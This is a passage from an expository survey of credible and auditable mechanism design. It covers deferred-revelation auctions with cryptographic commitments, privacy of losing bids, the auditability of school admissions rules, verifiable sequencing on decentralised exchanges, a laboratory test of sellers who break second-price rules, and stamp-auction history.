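Ada knows that the seller has broken the rules, so this is not a safe deviation in Akbarpour and Li's sense. But she has no reason to complain unless she expects to deal with the seller again and worries about being the victim next time. Banchio and colleagues call an auction *strongly credible* if it is credible and no secret deal of this kind would benefit both sides. Their definition covers deals with a single bidder, made before the seller hears from anyone else.

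The first-price auction can fail this test even with a public reserve. An ascending auction with the best reserve given the seller's cost passes it without a public announcement. One reason is that Ben stays in until the price reaches his value, so misleading him about the seller's cost or the number of rivals doesn't make him bid more.

The other reason is that the seller can return to earlier bidders. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, Ada has stayed in up to 60, and the seller has not yet called Ben. If the seller had to make Ben one final offer, with Ada's 60 as the fallback, the best price would be 80. Ben would accept one time in five, and revenue would average 64. But the seller can ask Ben whether he will go above 60 and, if he says yes, let the two compete. This procedure, which the rules already require, brings in about 65.3 on average.

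### Sealed bids that bidders open later

An ascending auction takes too many rounds for some online sales. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, propose an alternative with only two. Their *deferred revelation auction* uses the same kind of sealed message that can hide a mechanism's rules, but here it hides the bids:

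1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a cryptographic commitment to a bid. The auctioneer passes all the commitments on to every bidder.
2. Each bidder opens their commitment, and the auctioneer passes these openings on too.
3. The auctioneer runs an optimal auction on the opened bids. When bidders look alike to the seller, this is a second-price auction with the best reserve. Anyone who failed to open a commitment pays a fine to the winner.

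The seller can no longer invent a rival bid after seeing the winner's, because every bid has to match a commitment made in the first round. The seller can still commit to a fake bid in that round, before seeing any bids, but this only has the effect of raising the reserve price, and the seller has already chosen the best reserve.

Without the fine, the seller could make fake commitments and decide later which ones to open. Suppose there is one real buyer, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve is 1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of 2 and waits for the buyer's bid. If the buyer bids 2, the seller opens the fake bid, and the buyer, who wins ties, pays 2. If the buyer bids 1, the seller leaves the fake bid sealed, and the buyer pays 1. The dishonest seller earns 1.5 on average, while an honest one earns 1.

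A fine of 1 for leaving a bid sealed removes the seller's gain from the fake bid. When the buyer bids 1, the seller can either leave the fake bid sealed, collecting 1 and paying it back as a fine, or open it and sell nothing. Either way the seller ends up with 0, so the average falls back to 1. The fine has to go to the winner because a seller who collected it would only be paying themselves. In practice, bidders have to leave a deposit, since nobody can collect a fine from an invented bidder who disappears. An honest bidder whose connection fails before they can open their bid would also lose the deposit.

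The auction could instead stop whenever a bid stayed sealed. But then anybody could sabotage a sale by committing to a bid and never opening it. Restarting the auction would be worse, because the seller would already have seen some of the bids.

### How this avoids the trilemma

According to Akbarpour and Li's trilemma, an optimal auction cannot be static, strategy-proof and credible at once. The deferred revelation auction comes close to meeting all three requirements by relaxing each a little. It takes two rounds instead of one. Honesty is each bidder's best choice if the others also follow the instructions, but it may not be if a rival decides whether to open their bid by looking at other people's commitments.

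The auction is also credible only against a seller with limited computing power. A seller with unlimited computing power could find a way to open a commitment to 2 as if it were a commitment to 1, and so would earn more by cheating. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore call their auction *computationally credible*.

The commitments must also be impossible to alter without opening them. One common scheme seals a bid b as gᵇ × hʳ, where g and h are public numbers and r is a secret random one. Dividing the result by g produces a valid commitment to b − 1. A seller could do this to Ada's commitment without knowing her bid, present the result to her as a rival's bid, and open it once she had opened hers. Ada would then pay one dollar less than her bid. *Non-malleable* commitment schemes prevent this.

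### How large a fine

The fine that the auction needs depends on how likely very high values are. Ferreira and Weinberg measure this by how quickly a bidder's virtual value φ (the seller's net gain from selling to that bidder) rises with the bidder's value v. A distribution is *α-strongly regular* if

φ(v′) − φ(v) ≥ α(v′ − v)

for all v′ ≥ v. An α of 0 gives the ordinary regularity condition. An α of 1 gives the *monotone hazard rate* condition, which rules out distributions whose upper tails are heavier than an exponential one. Values spread evenly over a range easily satisfy it.

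If α is at least 1, a fine equal to the best reserve price is enough to stop the auctioneer from cheating, however many bidders there are. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each bidder would have to deposit 50.

When α is between 0 and 1, high values are more common and no fine is certain to remove every gain from cheating. Ferreira and Weinberg show that a large enough fine can make the gain as small as the designer likes, but the fine their proof uses grows very fast. For example, α is one half if the chance that a value exceeds x falls as 1/x². With ten bidders, their formula then gives a fine of 160,000 times the reserve to ensure that honesty earns at least 99 per cent of what cheating could earn. A smaller fine might be enough, but few bidders would leave a deposit close to this size.

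When α is 0, the auction can fail completely. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x above 1. Any honest price earns 1 on average. For any fine L, the seller can commit to ten fake bids, starting at 100L and each a hundred times the last. If the buyer's bid is below all of them, the seller opens every fake bid, keeps the item and pays no fine. Otherwise, the seller opens only the fake bids that the buyer has matched or beaten, and the buyer pays the highest of these. Each fake bid adds about 0.99 to average revenue. The seller pays fines only if the buyer's value is at least 100L, which is so unlikely that fines average at most 0.1. The seller therefore earns at least 9.8 on average after fines.

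These failures can happen only when bidders' values have no upper limit. If everybody knows that no bidder values the item at more than 1,000, a fine of 1,001 always deters the seller from leaving a fake bid sealed and selling to someone else. Real values do have limits, so in practice deterrence depends on whether bidders can afford the deposit.

### Rising deposits and public broadcasts

Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg (2022), in *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions*, make the deposit grow during the auction. Bidders commit to their bids at the start. The auctioneer then asks who has bid at least a certain amount, and each bidder who says yes leaves a deposit larger than that amount. If two or more remain, the auctioneer raises the threshold and asks for larger deposits. Once at most one bidder is willing to continue, all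 bidders, including those who quit, open their bids. Bidders who refuse to open, or whose bids contradict their earlier answers, lose their deposits to the winner.

Only bidders who claim high bids have to make large deposits. The thresholds can also rise quickly, because the final price comes from the opened bids and doesn't depend on where the questions stopped. An ordinary ascending auction takes 999 steps to go from 1 to 1,000 in increments of 1, but doubling the threshold each time takes only ten. Essaidi and colleagues prove that the auction is credible whenever bidders' values come from the same distribution and the best price for a single buyer is finite. The average number of rounds stays below a fixed limit, but an unlucky run can last much longer.

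*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, by Tarun Chitra, Matheus Ferreira and Kshitij Kulkarni, keeps the two rounds but changes who carries the messages. In the original auction, the seller promises to pass on every message but can withhold some. For example, the seller can hide Ada from Ben and ask her to reveal her bid early. If she bid 80, the seller then sends Ben a fake commitment to a slightly higher bid. Ada sees nothing wrong, and Ben thinks his only rival is the invented bidder. As in the first-price auction, the seller has used Ada's bid to set a reserve price for Ben.

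If bidders post their messages where everybody sees them at once, such as on a public blockchain, the seller can add fake bids but cannot delay, delete or change anybody else's. The seller also cannot add more bids once bidders start revealing theirs. Chitra and colleagues prove that the two-round auction is then fully credible for every α above 0. They also show that the same auction can fail for any α below 1 if bidders can communicate only through the seller.

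| Distribution of values, with no upper limit | Two rounds, seller passes messages on | Two rounds, public broadcast | Rising deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| α of at least 1 | credible | credible | credible |
| α between 0 and 1 | nearly credible, with very large fines | credible | credible |
| α of 0 | can fail | can fail | credible if the best single-buyer price is finite |

*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) extends the broadcast version to sales with several winners, as long as the permitted sets of winners form a matroid. A sale of five identical licences, with at most one per bidder, is a simple case. Bidders' deposits depend on how many commitments appear on the public ledger, and winners who refuse to pay can lose theirs too.

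### The privacy of losing bidders

In all these versions of the deferred revelation auction, every bidder eventually sees every losing bid. Bidders may have good reasons to object. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) cites a lawsuit in which Texas alleged that Google had encouraged advertisers to bid their true values and then used those bids to set a personal minimum price for each advertiser. Sellers may also prefer not to know the bids. When New Zealand sold radio spectrum by second-price auction, the government was criticized because the bids showed how much more the winners would have paid.

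Haupt and Hitzig ask how little a seller needs to learn. They say a procedure violates a bidder's *contextual privacy* if it lets the seller distinguish the bidder's true value from another value that would have led to the same outcome, given everybody else's values. A sealed-bid second-price auction routinely violates contextual privacy because the seller learns exactly how far the losing bids are below the price and how far the winning bid is above it.

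A seller who questions bidders one at a time cannot avoid some privacy violations. Suppose Ada values a painting at 100, and Ben and Cleo each value it at 9 or 10. The price is 9 if Ben and Cleo both have a value of 9, and 10 otherwise. If both values are 10, neither Ben nor Cleo could change the price alone, but together they could. The seller has to ask one of them first. If it is Ben, the seller learns that his value is 10, even though Cleo's value would have been enough to set the price. Haupt and Hitzig prove that such a violation must occur whenever a group of players can change the outcome together but none of them can do so alone.

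The seller can therefore only choose whom to protect, by questioning those people as late as possible. In an *ascending-join* auction, two bidders compete as the price rises, and whenever one drops out, the seller invites another to join. Suppose Ada's value is 80, Ben's is 60 and Cleo's is 30, and the seller starts with Ada and Ben. Ben drops out at about 60. Cleo declines to join at that price, so the seller never learns that her value is 30. This format always protects the winner, but it protects Cleo here only because the seller called her last. A related format that works down from high prices protects all the losers except the one who sets the price.

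In a Dutch auction, the seller learns only who won and at what price. But bidders learn more than they would in a sealed-bid first-price auction, because they can see that nobody has accepted the higher prices. Gao and Tang (2025) show in *Private From Whom?* that whenever the seller deals with bidders one at a time and doesn't randomise, any change that reduces what bidders learn must increase what the seller learns.

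A trusted intermediary or more advanced cryptography could calculate the result without showing the seller any unnecessary information. Haupt and Hitzig doubt that this would reassure everyone. They cite a survey in which only 61 per cent of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that it encrypts their messages.

### One name and one price

Nakamura and Okamoto showed that a second-price seller who deals with bidders in private cannot both stay credible and avoid learning how far the losing values fall below the price. With three bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 100, an honest price averages 50, but a seller who works down from the top to protect the losers' privacy can add another 25 on average without being caught. A credible procedure can guarantee this privacy to at most two bidders, however many take part.

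A short public announcement resolves the conflict. After the questions, the seller tells all the bidders the price and who set it. In the earlier example, the three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1. The seller works down from the top, stops at 10, and announces that the second bidder set a price of 10. To charge the winner 50, the seller would have to name another bidder who had agreed to 50, but no other bidder did. If the seller named the second bidder anyway, that bidder would know the announcement was false. The third bidder's value stays hidden from everyone, including the seller.

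The announcement has to be the same for everybody. If the seller could send separate messages, they could tell the winner that the second bidder had set a price of 50 and tell the second bidder nothing. A public announcement does reduce the second bidder's privacy, since everyone learns that their value is 10.

Publishing only the price and the name of the bidder who set it therefore gives most of the benefit of full publication, if the bidders are real. Nakamura and Okamoto assume that the seller cannot invent bidders. A seller who could would name an invented bidder as the one who set the price. Bidders who suspect this would need sealed bids and deposits to protect them, even though every losing bid then becomes public.

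## Whether players can check the outcome afterwards

In a second-price auction, announcing the winner's name and the price can be enough for bidders to check the outcome, because a single losing bid determines what the winner pays. School admissions are harder to check. A central office collects lists of preferred schools and scores from thousands of families and sends each family one result, which any other student's list might have affected. A family that knows the rules may therefore be unable to tell whether the office followed them.

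Schools and districts sometimes run admissions incorrectly. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) cites an audit of Chicago's public schools for 2016–17, which nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary admissions failed. Some principals didn't know the rules, and some of the failures may have been paperwork errors, but one principal had improperly admitted her four children, her niece and her nephew. In Boston in 2020, an internal communication breakdown kept numerous students from applying to the city's selective exam schools. The problem was discovered by a student's tutor rather than by the district's own audit.

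### Two ways to fill schools

Many cities fill school places by deferred acceptance, the procedure that matches American doctors to hospitals. Students apply to schools in order of preference, and a student who has been provisionally accepted can still lose the place in a later round to someone with a higher score. *Immediate acceptance* also starts with first choices, but every acceptance is final. A school that fills up in the first round has no room for a student who listed it second, however high that student's score.

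Suppose North and South have one place each, and East takes whoever is left. Each school scores applicants in its own way.

| Student | Choices, in order | Score at North | Score at South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | North, South, East | 70 | 90 |
| Ben | South, North, East | 90 | 70 |
| Cleo | North, South, East | 60 | 60 |

Under deferred acceptance, North keeps Ada and rejects Cleo. Cleo then applies to South, which prefers Ben, and she ends up at East. Ada and Ben get their first choices.

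### Checking a placement against a cutoff

Hakimov and Raghavan (2025), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, separate two doubts a student may have. The *verifiability problem* is whether the office computed the student's placement correctly, and the *transparency problem* is whether it used the promised procedure at all.

They show that an office can solve the verifiability problem by publishing *cutoffs*, the minimum scores that would have got a student into each school. In the example, the cutoffs are 70 at North and 70 at South. Cleo has 60 at both, so she can see that she qualified for neither. Under deferred acceptance, every student should get their favourite among the schools whose cutoffs they meet, so students can check their placements without seeing anybody else's list. (With one place per school, a cutoff is somebody's exact score. At a school with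 200 places, it reveals only the lowest score admitted.)

Cutoffs also expose crude favouritism if they are true. Suppose an official gives North to Cleo and sends Ada to East. The cutoffs are now 60 and 70. Ada has 70 and 90, so she can see that she qualified for both schools. The official could hide this from her by publishing false cutoffs of 95. Ben and Cleo would know that they got in with less, but neither has a reason to complain.

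A dishonest office may be able to cheat without publishing false cutoffs. Suppose it promises deferred acceptance as described above but secretly lets the schools make the offers. North makes an offer to Ben and South to Ada, because these are their highest scorers. Neither student hears from the school they prefer, so both accept. The cutoffs are now 90 at both schools, and the office can publish them truthfully. Ada has only 70 at North and Ben has only 70 at South, so both assignments look correct to them. All three students' checks succeed, although the promised procedure would have given Ada and Ben their first choices.

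To prevent this, Hakimov and Raghavan add a second tool. The office asks students for one school at a time instead of collecting complete lists, and students learn something from each reply. A suitable procedure of this kind can make placements verifiable even without cutoffs. The main result of *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* is that the two tools together also solve the transparency problem. Hakimov describes the threat as a corrupt designer who switches the mechanism or communicates false information. With both tools, students can detect any such deviation. A laboratory experiment strongly supported these remedies, which also work for immediate acceptance and top trading cycles.

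*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* points out that verifiability and transparency together are a stronger requirement than credibility. A credible seller may have many safe deviations, as long as none of them is profitable. The practical drawback is that families have to respond over several rounds instead of sending in one list.

### How many people must compare notes

Grigoryan and Möller leave the procedure as it is and ask how many participants would have to pool their information to catch a mistake. They say that a group *detects* a wrong outcome if the promised rule could not have given the group's members what they got, whatever everyone else reported. Write θ for the participants' reports, φ for the promised rule and ω for the outcome that the office announces. The *auditability index* of the rule is then

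max over θ and ω ≠ φ(θ) of min{ |I| : group I detects ω },

where |I| is the number of people in the group. The minimum picks the smallest group that can catch a given error, and the maximum picks the error that is hardest to catch. An index of 2 means that, whatever the error, some pair of participants could expose it. If the index equals the number of participants, some errors stay hidden until every last one of them contributes.

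Well-known rules tend to fall at one extreme or the other. The ranking below also draws on *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024), which covers top trading cycles and *serial dictatorship*, where students choose in a publicly known order.

| Rule | People needed in the hardest case |
|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance | 2 |
| First-price auction | 2 |
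| Majority vote between two options | just over half |
| Deferred acceptance | all |
| Top trading cycles | all |
| Second-price auction | all |

The example with three students shows why the two admissions procedures differ so much. Suppose the office again sends Ada to South and Ben to North. If it had promised immediate acceptance, Ada and Ben could prove the error by comparing their lists. Ada ranked North first and Ben ranked it second, so North cannot reject her in favor of him. Under this rule, a student's claim to a place depends only on how high they ranked the school and, among students who ranked it equally, on their scores. When a student is wrongly denied a place, the lists and scores of that student and the one who got it are therefore enough to prove the error.

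Under deferred acceptance, Ada and Ben cannot prove that the announced assignment is wrong, even if they show each other their lists and all their scores. For all they know, Cleo scored 80 at North instead of 60. North would then have kept Cleo and rejected Ada. Ada would have applied to South and displaced Ben, and Ben would have applied to North and displaced Cleo, who would have ended up at East. This is the assignment the office announced, and Ada and Ben would need Cleo's score to rule out this explanation. In a city with 1,000 students, any of the other 998 might have set off such a chain, so in the worst case Ada and Ben need to hear from all of them.

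Publishing more of the results does not solve this. Grigoryan and Möller prove that the index stays at its maximum even if the office publishes every student's list, the whole assignment and all the cutoffs. In the example, Cleo's score at North would still be missing. Hakimov and Raghavan avoid this problem by letting students learn from the process itself, which Grigoryan and Möller's measure leaves out.

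Chinese admissions systems have used hybrids of the two procedures, in which acceptances stay provisional while students work through their first few choices and then become final. Grigoryan and Möller show that making acceptances provisional for just the first two choices raises the index from 2 to the number of students, so these hybrids don't provide a gradual transition between the two procedures either.

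### What easy checking costs

Immediate acceptance is easy to audit, but it can leave students worse off for ranking schools honestly. Suppose Cleo really did score 80 at North. Ada lists North first and loses the place to Cleo. Her second choice is South, where she scored 90 and Ben scored 70, but Ben's place there is already final. Ada ends up at East, when she could have had South by listing it first. Many large American districts, including Boston's, have moved to deferred acceptance since the early 2000s, probably because it is strategy-proof. Parents there no longer need a strategy, but they are also less able to detect the office's errors.

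Serial dictatorship is both strategy-proof and easy to audit, but it requires every school to use the same order of students, so a music school cannot favour musicians while a science school favours scientists. Rules with an index of 1, under which a single student could catch any error, have a worse drawback. Grigoryan and Möller show that such rules sometimes fail to give everyone their first choice even when no two people want the same thing.

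The index may make deferred acceptance look worse than it is, because it measures the hardest errors to catch and real misconduct is often clumsy. If a principal admits a niece with a score of 40 over a stranger with 70 who wanted the place, those two applicants' combined information proves the breach even under deferred acceptance. A pair can miss an error only when nobody wants a place held by someone with a lower score, as when the office let the schools make the offers. That change hurt both Ada and Ben, but it gave North and South the students they had scored highest, so an office that answers to schools might be tempted to make it. Grigoryan and Möller also find that the index of deferred acceptance tends to be large for almost all combinations of lists and scores.

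The index also matters for official audits. When it is 2, an auditor who inspects a random 90 per cent of records has about an 81 per cent chance of catching even a well-hidden error, because that is the chance that the sample includes any particular pair of students. When the index equals the number of students, the same auditor cannot prove the best-hidden errors, because a single missing record could explain them. A lawsuit could likewise require the private records of two families in the first case and of the whole city in the second.

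### Votes, reserved places and bonds

The same count can be made for auctions and votes. Grigoryan and Möller show that exposing an overcharge in a second-price auction can require information from every bidder, because anyone left out might have made the bid that set the price. In a first-price auction, if the item goes to the wrong bidder, that bidder and the true highest bidder can prove the error together. In a majority vote between two options with 101 voters, disproving a false result can require 51 people to reveal how they voted. No other rule that treats all voters alike needs fewer in the worst case.

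The number of people needed to detect an error can also depend heavily on details of the rules, such as the order in which places are filled. Suppose a college has 100 places and reserves 20 for low-income students. If it fills the reserved places first, 22 people are always enough to detect an error. For example, a rejected student could team up with 21 admitted low-income students, at least one of whom scored lower. The reserved places went to the 20 low-income students with the highest scores, so the lowest scorer of the 21 must have won an open place ahead of the rejected student, who scored higher. If the college fills the open places first, low-income students may win many of those on merit and then 20 more from the reserve. Detecting an error can then take at least 81 people.

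Pycia and Ünver define auditability differently. *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in the Allocation of Discrete Resources* starts from Kenneth Arrow's condition that society's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how individuals rank those two. An auditor checking why the office chose one assignment over another therefore doesn't need anyone's full list. Pycia and Ünver show that the rules that are strategy-proof, auditable in this sense and efficient (no one could do better without someone else doing worse) are exactly the efficient rules that no group can manipulate together. When people trade houses they already own, top trading cycles is one of these rules, yet it comes last in Grigoryan and Möller's ranking. The two results are compatible because the auditor may have to ask everybody but needs very little information from each person.

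In *Self-Auditable Auctions*, Woodward asks how much a seller has to publish for players to check the outcome, and counts only errors that would benefit the seller. A disclosure policy audits an auction if the seller could not have done better with any other result that fits the published information. The main application is sales of many identical items, such as government bonds.

Suppose three bidders want one bond each and bid 98, 96 and 90, and an unsold bond is worth 80 to the seller. In a *discriminatory* auction, winners pay their own bids. A seller who says that only two bonds are for sale can secretly sell a third for 90 and gain another 10, because bidders see only their own results. But if the seller promises only to choose the most profitable sale, the rule already requires selling all three bonds at the prices bid, for a profit of 44, so the seller can't gain by secretly breaking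 the promise.

In a *uniform-price* auction, all winners pay the same price, such as the lowest winning bid. The most profitable honest choice is to sell two bonds at 96, for a profit of 32. But the seller can make 44 by charging each of the three bidders their own bid, and each will assume that theirs was the lowest winning bid. Woodward concludes that when the seller promises to maximise profit, the uniform-price auction needs extra disclosure but the discriminatory auction does not. Even in the discriminatory auction, a seller earns more on average if they can use disclosure to commit to a supply schedule.

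### The order of trades on an exchange

Checking is much easier when all the relevant information is already public, as it is on decentralised exchanges, where people trade digital tokens through a program on a blockchain. *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* (Ferreira and Parkes, 2023) studies exchanges that trade from a pool of two tokens. A *miner* collects users' trades into a block and decides the order in which they execute. The order matters because each purchase raises the price for the next buyer.

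On the exchange Uniswap, the product of the amounts of the two tokens in a pool has to stay constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 of one token and 10,000 dollars' worth of a second, so the product is 1,000,000. If a user buys 10 of the first token, 90 remain, so the pool must then hold 1,000,000/90, or about 11,111 dollars' worth of the second token, and the user pays the difference of about 1,111 dollars' worth.

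A miner can profit from this trade with a *sandwich attack*:

1. The miner buys 10 tokens first, for 1,111 dollars.
2. The user's purchase takes the pool from 90 tokens to 80 and costs 1,389.
3. The miner sells 10 tokens back and receives 1,389.

The miner has made 278 dollars without risk, which is the amount the user overpaid. Some services promise not to do this to users who send them trades privately, but Ferreira and Parkes point out that users cannot check whether the promise is kept.

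Under this proposal, miners commit to a published rule for ordering trades. If the token is more expensive than it was at the start of the block, the next trade must be a sale, and if it is cheaper, the next must be a purchase. When only purchases or only sales remain, the miner can order them freely. A miner who buys 10 tokens first must now execute any waiting sale, including the miner's own, before the user's purchase. The miner therefore sells at the price just paid and gains nothing, and the user pays 1,111.

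Anyone can check the order in the block against this rule using only the starting pool and the list of trades, without knowing which trades were the miner's. Anyone who finds a breach can prove it. Ada and Ben would have needed Cleo's private score to check their outcome.

Ferreira and Parkes prove that under any sequencing rule, some sets of trades allow a miner who obeys the rule to make a riskless profit. Their own rule guarantees only that, for each trade a self-interested miner includes, either the user gets a price at least as good as if theirs had been the only trade in the block, or the miner gains nothing by including it. For example, if two users each buy 10 tokens, the second has to pay 1,389 because of the first user's purchase, not because of the miner. The rule also lets miners choose which trades go into the block, and the guarantee assumes that they don't manipulate prices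 from one block to the next.

### Who looks, and what a breach costs

A public record helps only if somebody checks it. Most users of an exchange will never check the order of a block, and most families will not compare their scores with a list of cutoffs. One attentive person can be enough, as the tutor in Boston was, but that person needs the right information and a reason to speak up. Under immediate acceptance, the pair who could expose an error usually includes the student who benefited from it, who has little reason to report it.

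Detecting every breach would not deter miners unless a penalty followed. Ferreira and Parkes suggest that a miner who breaks the sequencing rule could lose money or reputation. The threat to reputation may not deter them much, because miners can be anonymous. A miner who has left a deposit of 200 dollars can make 278 dollars from the sandwich attack, forfeit the deposit and still gain 78 dollars. With a deposit of 500 dollars, the attack remains profitable on average if users catch and punish fewer than about 55 per cent of breaches.

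## What sellers and bidders do when the rules do not bind

The deposit calculation assumes that the miner breaks a rule whenever the expected gain is positive. Theories of credible auctions assume that sellers do the same and that bidders expect them to. These theories predict that in a second-price auction that nobody enforces, the seller will charge the winner's full bid, bidders will bid as they would in a first-price auction, and announcing the second-price rule will make no difference. Ahrash Dianat and Mikhail Freer ran the first direct test of this prediction in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*.

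### A seller who can set the price

Dianat and Freer recruited 285 people for sessions at the University of East Anglia. In each auction, two buyers bid for an imaginary item and a third participant, the seller, kept the revenue. The computer drew each buyer's value at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 100. Participants kept the same role for ten rounds, but the computer put them in new, anonymous groups each round, so no seller could build a reputation. Twenty tokens were worth £1, and people earned about £20 on average.

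Each person took part in one of three treatments:

- a first-price auction (72 people);
- a binding second-price auction (69 people);
- a non-binding second-price auction (144 people), in which the instructions gave the second-price rule, but the seller saw both bids and could then choose either buyer as the winner and charge any price up to that buyer's bid.

Only the seller and the winner saw the price, so an overcharged winner had no proof. But the instructions told buyers exactly what the seller could do, and everyone had to pass a quiz on the instructions before starting. In the first two treatments, the seller only collected the money. Buyers in all three treatments therefore knew that a person would receive what they paid, so a wish to be kind to the seller could not explain differences between treatments.

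| Treatment | Predicted bid per unit of value | Actual bid per unit of value | Average revenue (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 | 50 |
| Non-binding second-price | 0.50 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Binding second-price | 1.00 | 1.01 | 36 |

Buyers in first-price experiments usually bid more than theory predicts, so the 0.74 is no surprise. The important result is the gap between 0.74 and 0.83, because the theory says that these two auctions are the same. The gap was statistically significant and did not close in the last five rounds. (The average of 1.01 in the binding auction hides a lot of mistakes. Only 18 per cent of bids there exactly matched the buyer's value, and 39 per cent were higher.)

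The sellers also departed from the theory's predictions. Of the 48 who were free to overcharge, 3 never did, 22 sometimes did and 23 always did. Only 6 took the winner's full bid every time. Confusion doesn't seem to explain this, since sellers chose the higher bidder in 99 per cent of auctions.

On average, sellers took 60 per cent of the gap between the two bids, which probably understates what a typical seller did. Sellers overcharged in 82 per cent of auctions and usually took well over four fifths of the gap when they did, which would give an average of nearly 70 per cent. The actual average is lower because in nine auctions the seller charged less than the lower bid. If the bids are 50 and 52 and the seller charges 40, that counts as taking minus 500 per cent of the gap, so a few such cases lower the average a lot.

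Buyers seem to have had a fair idea of what to expect. Suppose everybody bids a fraction k of their value and sellers take a share α of the gap. A winner with a value of v faces a rival whose value averages v/2, so the average price is

kv/2 + α(kv − kv/2) = (1 + α)kv/2.

In equilibrium the winner pays v/2 on average, as in any auction that gives the item to the bidder with the higher value, so k = 1/(1 + α). With α at 0.6, buyers should bid 0.625 of their value. They bid 0.83, about 0.2 too high, but buyers in the first-price auction also overbid, by 0.24. After allowing for this tendency to overbid, buyers bid roughly as if they knew that sellers would take most but not all of the gap.

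### Why sellers held back

Dianat and Freer suggest that sellers dislike breaking a rule. In their model, a seller who overcharges pays a fixed psychological cost for breaking the rule at all, and a further cost that rises with the share of the gap they take. If c(α) is this second cost per token of the gap and γ is the fixed cost, overcharging gains the seller

(α − c(α)) × gap − γ.

For example, suppose c(α) is five eighths of α² and γ is 4 tokens. The seller then does best by taking either 80 per cent of the gap or nothing. Taking 80 per cent is worth 0.4 × gap − 4 tokens, so the seller overcharges only if the gap is more than 10 tokens. The fixed cost therefore explains why a seller might be honest when the bids are close together, and the rising cost explains why the same seller might stop short of the full bid when the bids are far apart.

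Both patterns appeared in the experiment. Sellers charged the second-highest bid about a fifth of the time, and overcharging became 4 percentage points more likely with each 10-token increase in the gap.

The sellers' reluctance to break the rule was different from a reluctance to lie. In a separate task, the computer showed each seller a number from 1 to 10 and paid them, in pounds, half the number they reported. Of the 48 sellers, 43 reported the true number, although some could have earned several pounds more by lying. But only three sellers never overcharged, so at least 40 of the truthful ones overcharged a buyer at least once. Perhaps they did not think of this as lying, because a seller can set a price without saying anything false. The truthful sellers took a third less of the gap than the others, but only five sellers lied, which is a small group for comparison.

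Sellers might also have charged less than they could out of sympathy for the buyer. To find out, Dianat and Freer recruited another 72 people and repeated the non-binding auction without mentioning the second-price rule. The instructions said only that the seller would see both bids, choose a winner and set a price no higher than the winner's bid. A seller who cared about the buyer's earnings would have had as much reason to be generous as before.

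Without the rule, sellers took 87 per cent of the gap, compared with 60 per cent with it, and charged more than the lower bid in 95 per cent of auctions instead of 82 per cent. Buyers' bids fell to 0.75 of their value, almost the same as in the first-price auction. So sympathy can explain only a small part of the sellers' restraint.

The announced rule therefore changed what both sides did even though nothing enforced it, which counts against the view that a bare announcement is worthless. But buyers still could not rely on the rule, because nearly half of the sellers broke it every time. An unenforced rule also makes a buyer's decision harder than in a first-price auction, where a buyer has to guess only what the other buyer will bid. Here they also have to guess whether the seller is one of the 3 honest ones or one of the 6 who take everything. Dianat and Freer see this as a strong argument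 for auctions that sellers have no reason to rig. They also suggest publishing the two highest bids, much as an admissions office can publish cutoffs.

The sellers had no reason to want a binding rule, because they earned 53 tokens per auction when they could break the second-price rule and 36 when they could not. The theory predicts 33 in both cases because buyers should lower their bids enough to cancel the seller's gain from breaking the rule, but these buyers did not lower their bids enough.

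### How far the experiment reaches

The participants were strangers who played ten rounds for small amounts of money. A gap of 20 tokens was worth only £1, and sellers were more willing to break the rule for larger gaps, so they might be much less scrupulous when selling something as expensive as a painting. Their restraint may also wear off over time, since they took 29 percentage points more of the gap in the second half of the experiment than in the first, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. On the other hand, real sellers often have a reputation to protect, which the experiment deliberately removed.

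The experiment also assigned each buyer to an auction. In a real market, buyers who distrust a seller can go elsewhere, and those who stay may be the most trusting. Dianat and Freer leave the effects of this choice to later research. Stamp collectors have faced the same choice for more than a century.

### Stamp dealers and mailed bids

Stamp dealers used second-price auctions long before Vickrey described them. The earliest that Lucking-Reiley found for *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (2000) was in 1893, when Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts, asked for bids by post and promised to sell each lot for 1 to 10 cents more than the second-highest bid. In 1897 a New York dealer, William P. Brown, explained the rule to customers with an example. If the offers for a lot were $1.60, $2 and $10, the $10 bidder would get it for $2.10. The winner had to rely on Brown to report the second-highest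 offer as $2 and not $9.

Collectors knew of the risk. Herbert Trenchard, who owned nearly 100,000 stamp sale catalogues, told Lucking-Reiley that he would not send bids by post to a company he had no confidence in, and that in mail sales "I try to make more conservative bids." The buyers in the laboratory also bid conservatively, but Trenchard had the added option of staying away. He also worried that an unusually high bid might prompt the dealer to re-examine the stamp, discover what the bidder had noticed about it, and withdraw it from the sale. Proof that the dealer had calculated the price correctly would not prevent this.

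Jeff Purser, a former stamp auctioneer in Connecticut, described the temptation sellers face to break such rules. In the 1980s, his company promised to reduce every winning mail bid to one step above the next highest, and at first it did. Then an elderly customer who trusted the company sent in some high bids, and Purser billed him the full amount of his bid on every lot because a bank loan was due the next day. His wife Melissa, who helped run the business, saw the invoice. She agreed to let it go only if the next catalogue said that lots would sell at one step above the second-highest bid "unless we need the money". Purser recalculated all the invoices and decided to leave the business.

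The customer had noticed nothing, so the objection had to come from someone inside the company. Having to state the real rule in public changed Purser's mind, which fits the idea that people dislike breaking a rule they have announced. But one person's confession cannot show how common such overcharging was.

An auctioneer's temptation to inflate a price depends on how much of the increase they keep. An auctioneer who inflates the price of a stamp by $100 gains all of it if they own the stamp, and about $25 if they are selling it for somebody else at the fees usual in 2000. eBay charged 5 per cent or less at the time, so it would have gained at most $5. It also published the losing bids with the bidders' email addresses, so a suspicious winner could check them.

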